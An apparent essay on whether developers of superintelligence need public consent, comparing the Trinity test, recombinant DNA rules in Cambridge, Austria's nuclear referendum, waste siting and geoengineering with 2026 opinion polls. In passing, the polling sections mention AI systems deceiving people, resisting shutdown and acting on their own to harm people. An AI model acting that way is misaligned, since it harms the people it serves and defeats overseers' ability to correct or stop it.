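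In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp argue that these researchers do more than study the danger, because their field is deliberately gaining political influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General used its ideas, and think tanks have taken its advice to the British government. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, often with money from technology billionaires. Cremer and Kemp think it is highly risky to give such a small group privileged influence over the fate of humanity.

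They also concede that a view isn't wrong just because the people who hold it are unrepresentative. A panel perfectly representative of the world's population could not tell from its own experience whether a method for controlling a superintelligence would work, so it would have to ask people who had studied the problem, however unusual their backgrounds. Brighouse and Fleurbaey sensibly propose that experts get no extra votes, because knowing more about a technology doesn't entitle them to speak for other people's interests, but that they may have as much influence as they can gain by persuading voters.

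Cremer and Kemp suggest separating the study of how humanity might die out from the ethical question of what would be bad about it. Researchers could then estimate the chance of extinction while the public decided what chance to accept. That would be an improvement, but researchers would still have to choose which outcomes to study. Someone who cares most about keeping humans in charge will want an estimate of the risk of losing control, even if everybody survives. The public therefore needs a say in which outcomes researchers study, as well as a vote afterwards on what risk to accept.

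## How have societies decided about comparable risks?

In 1945 a few scientists and officials made decisions about a dangerous technology on everyone's behalf. In the 1970s, however, an American city council and the voters of a European country each made the final decision about a technology that many experts had already approved.

### The first atomic explosion

The nearest precedent for risking everyone's life at once is Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. During the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, some physicists worried that the explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that released enough energy to cause more fusion nearby, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere and end life on Earth.

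A fusion reaction in the air could spread only if each newly heated region gained more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation. In a report, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts very easily, and still found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the summary quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. But Häggström points to the report's last sentence, where the physicists acknowledged that their argument's complexity and lack of good experimental support made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

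This report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test, though Häggström writes as if the project had it beforehand. The people who approved the test relied on earlier calculations. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had carried a greater risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Most of the physicists still thought ignition was practically impossible, and Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, a senior official in wartime research, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

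Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly set a limit on the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him years later, wrote that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. The Konopinski report gives margins of safety, not probabilities, so it is unclear how anyone could have calculated such a figure. But if that was his limit, he was prepared to accept about 7,000 expected deaths on behalf of the 2.3 billion people then alive. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is more than 16,000 times that limit.

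Nobody asked the public about the Manhattan Project, or even warned people living near the Trinity test site about fallout. Asking would have revealed the bomb to the enemy, and many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany surrendered two months before the test, but the project continued because the war with Japan was still going on and the bomb was nearly ready. A race can give people a reason to start a project without asking the public, and they may still not ask after the race ends.

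In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a high-pressure physicist who won a Nobel Prize later that year, worried that an underwater atomic bomb test might ignite the sea. He thought the argument for taking even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He was more worried that people would turn against science if they later learned the case for safety had been flimsy.

Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but wrote that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". The risks of AI are harder to assess than those of the Trinity test. The Manhattan Project's physicists had a good theory of nuclear reactions, and a more thorough calculation in 1979 ruled out igniting the air or the oceans, but nobody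 has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would do. AI is also harder to stop, because no government controls all the frontier developers, whereas the US government could have cancelled Trinity with a single order. But the developers have a weaker excuse for not asking the public, because the danger is not a military secret and their own staff discuss it openly.

### Biologists at Asilomar and citizens in Cambridge

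Biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA, DNA combined from different organisms, much more openly. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was preparing to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the biologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object that such work could put the virus's genes into bacteria that live in the human gut. In 1974 Berg and several colleagues called on scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria new resistance genes, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

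Molecular biologists paused research on recombinant DNA, a promising technology, before anyone was hurt, which frontier AI developers have not done. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on how to resume. But *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) explains that the meeting discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, told the participants that they couldn't decide this without the public. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) also questions how representative the meeting was, partly because Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there.

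The public had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at P3, the second-highest of four containment levels. Harvard advertised a meeting about the building in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. After a local weekly reported the plan in June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records that he told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including him, were laypeople. The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

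The council also set up a review board. The city manager appointed residents who included a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. In a letter explaining his choices, he said he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had also rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute was among scientists and few of them had open minds about it. The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides like a jury, according to Cambridge Day.

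The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the national guidelines required. It also concluded that scientists should not settle questions of risk and benefit within their own "inner circles". In February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The ordinance banned the most dangerous experiments and required P3 experiments to use weakened organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories had to train their staff, monitor them for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee had to include a community member, and the city could fine violators $200 a day or close their laboratories. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for the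 ordinance after failing to get one.

The board's work is some evidence that ordinary people can learn enough in a few months to judge a complex technology, which Barnett doubted. Its members understood the dispute well enough to write detailed rules, and they didn't simply defer to Harvard or to Vellucci. The disaster people feared never happened, and many scientists later decided that they had exaggerated the danger. The board couldn't have known this in 1976, so it was reasonable to allow the research but watch it closely.

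Some researchers avoided the rules by working elsewhere. Scheffler reports that Harvard biologists borrowed laboratory space in New York, and that the chemist Walter Gilbert went to a British biological warfare laboratory to clone genes. But Biogen, a company Gilbert helped found, later chose Cambridge for its American laboratory. One reason was that the city had already settled its dispute over recombinant DNA, while neighbouring cities might still introduce unexpected rules. Biogen also helped to revive the Cambridge ordinance, which the city had accidentally repealed in 1978. The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and ninety of its communities have rules on recombinant DNA. The rules didn't prevent this growth, but they may not have caused it, since Biogen also badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT.

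The ordinance could protect Cambridge from accidents in its own laboratories, but not from an organism that escaped in New York and spread. The chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee had asked why people talked only about Cambridge, since an escaped organism could threaten the whole world. He meant to calm the city's residents, but his point also gave people elsewhere a good reason to want a say. A city that banned a training run would not even make its own residents safer, because a superintelligence built in the next county would endanger them just as much.

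Cambridge could also learn from accidents and tighten its rules. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to test water from the sewers and answer the city's questions. Learning in this way would be impossible after an AI accident that caused human extinction.

### Austria votes on a finished reactor

In 1978 Austria held a national referendum on whether to switch on a completed nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The plant had faced little opposition at first. According to Bayer's history of the dispute, *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, more than half of the people in the region supported it in the early 1970s and over 30% were indifferent.

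When opposition grew, the government assumed that people objected because they knew too little. In autumn 1976 it began an information campaign in which experts were to present the arguments for and against nuclear power at public meetings. Local protest groups had joined in a national movement earlier that year. Opponents wanted to challenge the decision, not have it explained to them. They packed the halls and accused the experts of working for the nuclear lobby, and the news coverage helped their movement grow.

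Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted the conservative People's Party to share responsibility for opening the plant. When it refused in the summer of 1978, he called a referendum so that his party wouldn't have to decide alone. On 5 November, 1,606,308 people voted against opening the plant and 1,576,839 voted for it, according to *The Year 1978*. The no side won by 29,469 votes, but because turnout was 64%, fewer than a third of eligible voters had voted no.

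Some voters may have been voting on Kreisky rather than the plant. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which made People's Party members campaign harder against the plant, according to *1974–1978*, an account by Austria's museum of contemporary history (hdgö). The anti-nuclear group PLAGE replies that in a 1980 poll of 1,500 people, when Kreisky's job was no longer at stake, 52.5% would still have voted no. But a poll of that size can easily be wrong by two or three percentage points, and Bayer finds that opinion moved in favour of opening the plant over the following years.

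The vote also raised the question of who should decide. Vienna, the nearest big city to the plant, voted 55% in favour, while Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, voted 84% against. People in Vorarlberg had earlier fought plans for a Swiss reactor just across their border, and probably saw the referendum as a vote on nuclear power in general. Vorarlberg's votes would have counted for less if votes had been weighted in proportion to people's stakes in this one plant, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle suggests.

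Despite these faults, the result held. Parliament banned nuclear power a month later with no votes against, and both large parties accepted that only another referendum could reverse the decision. In 1980 trade unions organised a petition to reopen the question, and in 1985 the government tried to arrange a second vote but failed. The owners then gave up on the plant, which had cost 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion), according to *After the Referendum*. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended the remaining support.

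Austria shows that a referendum can settle a yes-or-no question, even by a tiny margin, if both sides accept the procedure. It also shows that a country can abandon a technology after paying for it. This is somewhat encouraging for Bostrom's plan to develop superintelligence quickly and pause before deploying it. But a finished superintelligence might not stay safe through years of debate, as a reactor that nobody has switched on can.

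The no vote also applied only to Austria. Neighbouring countries kept their reactors, some of Zwentendorf's staff found jobs in the German nuclear industry, and fallout from Chernobyl reached Austria anyway. The vote did remove the danger from Austria's own plant. But if Austrians voted against superintelligence and another country built it, they would face the same risk of extinction as if they had voted yes.

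### Who will take the nuclear waste?

A country with nuclear reactors has to put the waste somewhere, and few people want it near them. The United States tried to impose a site. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to stop comparing locations and study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power stations. The governor used his right under the law to object in 2002, but the law also let Congress overrule him, and it did. Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Washington until the Obama administration abandoned the project. The government had spent about $15 billion, and the country still has no permanent repository for the spent fuel from its power stations.

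Finland instead passed a law in 1987 that gives a municipality's council a veto over any nuclear waste repository proposed there. The waste company studied several places and proposed Eurajoki, whose council voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000. The Finnish parliament approved the plan the following year by 159 votes to 3, and the company has since dug the repository. In 2012 an American commission on nuclear waste recommended a similar approach, called consent-based siting, in which the government looks for communities willing to take a repository.

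Eurajoki and Nevada differed in more than the veto. Eurajoki already had two reactors, which brought it taxes and jobs, while Nevada had lived with years of nuclear weapons tests. Still, the power to refuse probably made it easier for Eurajoki to agree. The company had to persuade the council, and the council had less reason to distrust proposals it could reject.

Even so, seven councillors voted against, so the council's approval did not mean that every resident consented. The waste will also remain dangerous for more than 100,000 years, and no one could ask the people who will live in Eurajoki during that time.

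A local veto is practical because most of the danger stays near the site and the company can try another town. If every town refuses, the waste can stay in storage at the power stations for decades, which is undesirable but not catastrophic. A town can also refuse a data centre because of its noise or demand for electricity, but if the company builds a superintelligence elsewhere, the town faces the same risk of extinction. Everyone on Earth is in the position of the host municipality, so the company can't turn to a different group for consent. Giving everyone a veto would raise Hansson's problem again, because hardly anything could go ahead.

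### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the Earth's climate, and Häggström thinks it may be the closest analogy to deploying superhuman AI, because both could greatly affect virtually everyone. The most discussed method is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. A single rich country could probably afford to do this, and people elsewhere could not opt out of the changes to their weather.

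In a 2016 paper that Häggström cites, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong discusses explicit, implicit and hypothetical consent to geoengineering and observes that most writing on the subject has relied on explicit consent. Nobody could collect explicit consent from every person, and the other two kinds have the same weaknesses for geoengineering as for AI.

The best-known attempt to begin field research was SCoPEx, a Harvard project that planned to release up to two kilograms of chalk-like particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. In 2021 the team wanted to test the balloon and its equipment near Kiruna in northern Sweden, without releasing particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous Sámi people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. They said that the researchers had not consulted the Sámi, and that a technology with worldwide consequences needed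 worldwide agreement first. The project's advisory committee recommended delaying the flight until the team had talked to people in Sweden. The flight never happened, and Harvard announced in 2024 that the project had ended.

The test would have endangered hardly anyone. The Sámi were objecting to the first step towards a technology that might later affect everybody, much as someone might object to a harmless training run because of the models that will follow it. A project is easier to stop at that stage, before companies and governments have invested heavily. But stopping research also has a drawback, because people can't give informed consent to a risk that nobody has studied. And the Sámi could not speak for everyone with a stake in the result, including people in very hot countries who might want the planet cooled.

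Their objection worked largely because Harvard had set up a committee to listen to critics and then followed its advice. In Mexico in 2022, the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched two balloons carrying sulphur dioxide without asking for permission. The quantities were tiny, but Mexico's government announced that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved its launches to Nevada. Public objections had stopped only the developer that was willing to listen. AI companies that call themselves careful give a similar reason for continuing to build the technology, arguing that if they stopped, less careful companies would carry on.

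Geoengineering would be easier to stop than AI in several ways. Cooling the planet noticeably would take fleets of aircraft flying for years, which other governments would see. If the flights stopped, most of the particles they had released would fall out of the air within a year or two, although temperatures could then rise dangerously fast. Geoengineering has also earned companies little money so far, while AI companies earn billions of dollars from each generation of models. Much of the work on the next generation is hidden from outsiders. Several companies in the United States and China could build a superintelligence, and if one of them did and lost control of it, it would not matter how many of the others had agreed to stop.

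## What do people say when they are asked?

No country has voted on whether companies may build superintelligence, but pollsters often ask about AI, mostly in the United States. Three American polls from September 2026, the month Coxon resigned from Anthropic, found widespread worry about AI and a wish to slow its development.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They want to slow AI development but not stop it, and they are optimistic about what it will do for science.

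The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

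AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on this.

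Häggström wants an election on AI risk, but one might not help American voters much now, because 39% trust neither party to handle AI well.

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the warnings of September. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of adults held this view in February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 71% did in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll. Perhaps people without a firm view tend to pick "about right" when they have to choose.

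### Asking about superhuman AI

Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may have a risk other than extinction in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) covers a danger closer to the one Coxon and Hubinger describe. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. The survey first described superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of the respondents, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it and about 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe, so 64% opposed developing it under current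 conditions. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The introduction to the questions may have affected these answers. It said that superhuman AI might arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, because AI at that level could speed up its own improvement. It attributed this claim to "many AI researchers" and did not mention those who disagree. But it also said that supporters expect enormous benefits, and people took those benefits seriously, as this table of their answers shows.

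| | All adults | High knowledge of AI | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges is a good reason to develop it | 67% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Ending disease, ageing and death is a good reason to develop it | 58% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Potential human extinction is a good reason not to | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |

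People who knew more about AI were more likely to count extinction as a reason not to build it, which is evidence against the view that the public is afraid only because it is ignorant. But the measure of knowledge was a quiz about what AI can already do, and it gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. Worried people are more likely to have heard about those abilities, so the quiz partly measured worry. People who used AI daily or worked in technology were more open to unrestricted development.

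The earlier comparison by age suggested that people with many years left should be more cautious than people with few. AP-NORC did find more concern among adults under 30 than among those over 60. But in the Bryson Gillette survey, opponents of superhuman AI tended to be older and supporters younger. So people probably don't answer by working out how many years of life they stand to gain or lose.

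### Most of the world is not American

Americans make up about 4% of the people superintelligence might kill, and people in some other countries are much more positive about AI. The polling company Ipsos asked people in 2024 whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 83% in China and 80% in Indonesia agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its online samples in countries like China and Indonesia are wealthier, more urban and better educated than the general population.

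People can like today's AI products without accepting a risk of extinction. A woman in Jakarta may love a translation app and have no opinion about superintelligence. Still, the rest of the world may not share Americans' views. If poorer countries expect more from AI, a worldwide vote might favour the companies more than an American one would. The benefits would also be different for a farmer in Malawi, who may have no doctor nearby to compare with an AI one.

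### Why a poll is not consent

The 73% who worry about human survival may still accept the risk, just as a patient can be very concerned about an operation and still sign the consent form. The others haven't necessarily accepted it, since they may think the danger too unlikely to worry about or may not have thought about it before the interviewer called. Polls about concern also don't measure what chance of extinction people would accept, because one person may be very concerned about a 1% chance and another only somewhat concerned about a 10% chance.

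Barnett has suggested that a common-sense view would accept a chance of extinction nearer 1% than 0.1% in return for getting AI's benefits sooner, while one of his critics guessed the opposite. Pollsters could ask people directly, but the answers would be hard to interpret. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a report on an earlier poll about a warning from the Center for AI Safety, cautions that people who answer with a probability may not understand what it implies. Someone who would accept "a 1% chance" of extinction might reject the same risk if it were described as an expected 80 million deaths.

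People's answers also depend on which choices the pollster offers. Just under two-thirds of the people Bryson Gillette surveyed supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it was proven safe. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to choose one of four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful AI systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Apparently, many people who support a pause would choose something milder if it were offered.

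Worry about extinction depends just as much on the question asked. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, and an estimated 4% chose AI, against 42% who chose nuclear war. AI has advanced greatly since then, so some of the difference from Quinnipiac's 73% is probably a real change of opinion. But both results could be true, because someone can worry about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to kill everyone.

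People sometimes contradict themselves too. The Future of Life Institute emphasised that only 5% of Americans wanted fast, unregulated development. Yet when people in the same survey rated each approach separately, 52% of those who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Also, 23% of all adults called potential human extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may consider extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably misread the double negative.

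Support for safety rules is less sensitive to wording. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which favours such rules, gave American voters several sets of options for advanced AI. The Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever those were an option. The Institute wrote the alternatives, but Quinnipiac's 86% supports the same conclusion. So politicians can be fairly confident that the public would welcome safety rules, at least in the United States.

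Even a perfectly worded poll would lack most of what makes consent valid. Pollsters don't explain the danger to respondents or check that they have understood it, as a surgeon would before operating. A careless answer has no consequences for respondents, because the companies will do the same whatever they say. Respondents also haven't released the companies from any duty, and they know the pollster isn't asking them to, just as someone who tells a pollster that doctors should operate more often hasn't agreed to surgery.

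### Can opposition count as refusal?

Strictly speaking, opposition in a poll isn't a refusal of consent either. Opposition is an attitude, as Simmons says of approval, while refusing is something a person does. But this helps the companies very little, because someone who needs consent may not go ahead just because nobody has refused. If a woman has told only a friend that she would rather her neighbour didn't borrow her car, she hasn't refused him, but he still needs her permission to take it.

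Opposition matters more when a company claims that people have agreed silently or would agree if they were asked. Davis treats tacit consent as a presumption that contrary evidence can overturn, and a poll in which 64% of people oppose superhuman AI under current conditions is such evidence. The poll also counts against the claim that people would accept the risk on reflection, though less strongly, since their views might change if they learned more. A company that relies on hypothetical consent should at least explain why it expects people's views to change so much.

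About half of that opposition comes from the 34% who would allow superhuman AI once it is shown to be safe. A company can't treat these people as having agreed just because it is confident that its AI is safe, but it could try to meet their condition. They would also have to accept someone's judgement that the condition had been met. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people most often wanted international scientific organisations or government regulators to decide about advanced AI, and technology companies came fourth.

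### When people have time to think

Several organisations have tried to find out what people think about AI after learning about it and discussing it. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In a deliberative poll, people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questions again. This lets researchers measure how the discussion changes opinions. Afterwards, most participants in each country thought AI had a positive effect, but they had discussed how chatbots should behave, not whether to build superintelligence.

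Anthropic's best-known experiment with public input had a similar limit, because participants voted online without hearing from experts or discussing the issues with one another. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, and Anthropic trained a small model on the results. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own principles. The model was less biased than one trained on those principles and about as capable. The exercise later led Anthropic to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for its Claude models.

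In the same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI systems. These projects resemble the Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed how research should proceed but not whether it should. The companies chose the question and could ignore any answer they disliked.

A government can ask broader questions, but it may ask them too late. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act the previous December. The residents' advice could still influence how governments applied the law and what they did next, but not those terms. In Cambridge, by contrast, Harvard's most dangerous experiments were on hold while the review board worked, and the city council turned the board's advice into law within weeks.

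### A hundred people and several months

Ryan Greenblatt put a more ambitious version to Matthew Barnett in their 2025 debate. He imagined a panel of 100 people picked at random from everyone who can speak and read English. They would spend several months reading and talking to experts, then decide how much risk of violent disempowerment to accept in return for faster AI, and whether speeding up AI worldwide was a good idea. Greenblatt asked what the panel would conclude, and whether Barnett would change his mind if it strongly disagreed with him.

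Barnett guessed that the panel would want AI development to continue at roughly its current rate, perhaps slightly slower, with more regulation of familiar problems such as job losses and harm to children. He expected a large minority to insist on staying ahead of China. He reasoned that most experts and policy-makers who had studied the subject held similar views, and that randomly chosen citizens would largely defer to them.

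That prediction may already be out of date. Fortune notes that by October 2026 even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown to let regulation catch up. A panel that deferred to experts might now be considerably more cautious than Barnett expected. The Cambridge board is also evidence that panels don't simply defer, since its members added safeguards that the national guidelines didn't require.

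Barnett said the panel probably wouldn't change his mind, even if it wanted to pause AI. One of his reasons was that people need far longer than a few months to understand a subject this complex. He compared the panel to people who have read about vaccines online for a few months, and said we should trust people with PhDs to design vaccine policy instead. That is a good reason to let specialists estimate how often a vaccine causes harm, but knowing more immunology doesn't settle how much harm is acceptable. Governments normally leave that decision to people who answer to voters.

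Barnett's prediction is also in some tension with his refusal to defer to the panel. If the panel followed expert opinion, as he expected, its conclusion would deserve about as much trust as the experts he recommends. Expertise on AI is much less settled than expertise on vaccines, as Barnett could reply, but that also makes the PhDs a weaker alternative to the panel.

Barnett's more interesting reason is that the panel would answer the wrong question. He wants to know what people prefer for their own lives, and he thinks they reason very differently about large policies and the good of the world. Someone might vote to pause AI because it seemed the responsible thing to say, but badly want the medicine it could bring her. A careful organiser could first ask the panel to decide which policy was best, and then ask each member privately what chance of death she would accept for herself and her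 children in return for a longer life. If the two answers differed widely, Barnett would learn something about the preferences he cares about.

Even a unanimous decision by the panel would not be consent, because nobody has authorised its 100 members to accept the risk for anyone but themselves. The panel could provide rough evidence about hypothetical consent, by showing what some real people decide once they are well informed. If 60 members favoured going ahead, chance alone could easily have produced a panel with ten more or ten fewer in favour. A panel of English speakers would also leave out most of humanity.

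### What people do

Greenblatt suspected that Barnett would disregard the panel because Barnett relies on revealed preferences, which people show by what they choose instead of what they say. For example, an economist can estimate how much people value a shorter commute from how much more they pay to live near work. Barnett points out that people spend enormous sums on healthcare and medical research, and very little on preventing human extinction. He infers that they care much more about surviving and living well now than about the survival of the species.

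Barnett also defends faster AI mainly because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he observes that outside debates about AI, people are almost never asked why they focus on effects on people living now rather than on the next few billion years.

One problem with his inference is that people can buy healthcare for themselves but can't buy their own protection from extinction. A woman who pays $1,000 for a heart scan gets the whole benefit. Giving $1,000 to AI safety research would reduce her own risk by far too little to notice, and she would get the same protection if other people paid and she didn't. Economists call this kind of protection a public good, and expect people to spend too little on it even when everybody wants it. Few people donate to the army,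 for example, but that doesn't show they are indifferent to invasion.

Other choices suggest that people would give up a great deal to avoid a risk to everyone, as Americans did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Charles Jones also bases his estimate of how much the United States should spend on reducing AI risk largely on a revealed preference, the extra wages that workers accept for dangerous jobs. The same kind of evidence that Barnett uses to play down extinction can therefore support far more spending on safety, even if people care only about themselves.

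People's use of AI products is limited evidence that they consent to the risks, though a company might appeal to it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024. They evidently find it useful, but Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, says that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". And 31% of employed adults said that their job requires them to use AI, so their use of it at work reveals little about what they want.

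Many people who use AI also want its makers to slow down. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 27% of Americans had never used AI tools, so up to 73% had. In September, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop until they could evaluate safety. If both figures held at the same time, about half of Americans had used AI and wanted its development slowed or halted. These positions are consistent, just as a commuter can drive to work every day and vote for a lower speed limit because driving more slowly on her own would not make the road much safer.

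People's answers also have weaknesses as evidence. Expressing support for independent safety standards requires no sacrifice, and someone might change their mind if the standards delayed a cure their father needed. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" doesn't specify how long the delay would be, and someone willing to wait six months might refuse to wait twenty years.

Barnett adds that even people's stated values don't show an overriding concern for the distant future. He cites Schubert and colleagues, who found that people asked in the most straightforward way "do not find human extinction uniquely bad". Most of the British and American participants saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and one that killed 80% of humanity than between that catastrophe and extinction. More of them saw the second difference as bigger when the researchers prompted them to think about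 the long-term consequences. They still thought that extinction should be prevented. Someone who minds extinction mainly because it would kill her and her family has as much reason to refuse a 5% chance of it as someone who minds the loss of a billion years of history.

A binding referendum would avoid some of the weaknesses of both kinds of evidence. Voters can together choose a public good that none of them could buy alone, and they know the result will have consequences. The Austrians who voted on Zwentendorf had good reason to expect a no vote to waste a finished power station. Each voter could still be careless, since one vote rarely decides a referendum. But a public campaign beforehand would at least give people a reason to consider what they might gain and lose, which few have when a pollster calls.

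## What standard should frontier AI development meet?

No government has announced a referendum on superintelligence, and companies are continuing development without one. Anyone who accepts that a developer can't get everyone's consent still has to say what standard it should meet instead. The least demanding standard would require it to obey existing law and sell products that people want, while the most demanding would require every company to stop development until most of humanity agrees.

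### Ordinary law and the market

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, defends something close to the least demanding standard. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports Sacks's reply that the companies could simply "agree not to build" superintelligence and should stop asking the government for an approval process. He thinks that customers and product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products, already discipline them. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

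Liability has advantages. Courts judge harm that has already happened, so nobody has to agree beforehand on how likely it was, and inventors don't need official permission to try something new. From 9 December 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so people harmed by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

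But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. A company worth $2 trillion could pay at most a fifth of that, and the accident would probably destroy most of its value. Its owners would therefore have too little reason to prevent even a disaster that humanity could survive.

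The prospectus also warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who reads this and decides not to buy the shares still faces the risk.

### A limit set by a public authority

In other dangerous industries, a regulator decides how much risk is too much. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should be no more likely than one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators treat a plant's risk of killing an individual member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether limits like these could work for AI.

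Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year. That is 100 times the level that British regulators call unacceptable. The nuclear limit also applies only to people who live near one plant, while Hubinger's estimate covers everyone alive.

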